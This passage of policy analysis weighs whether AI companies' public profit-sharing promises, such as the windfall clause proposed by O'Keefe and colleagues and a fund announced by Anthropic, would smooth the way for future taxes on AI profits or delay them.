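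Both effects seem plausible for AI, and there is little direct evidence on which would be stronger. A public promise gives campaigners a figure to compare with what a tax would raise, and a body that has already sent money to millions of people could later distribute tax revenue. But a fund that earns the company praise and pays out slowly could make a tax look unnecessary for years.

The terms of a company's promise could affect whether it prepares the way for taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that an appropriate tax should replace the clause, with an independent body deciding whether the tax is good enough. They wouldn't let a badly designed national tax cancel a global clause that was working well. A company that wanted to prepare the way for taxes could go further by promising to keep paying until such a tax took effect and to spend nothing on fighting it. Anthropic's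 ban on political uses of its fund's shares doesn't cover other money that the company or its owners might spend on politics.
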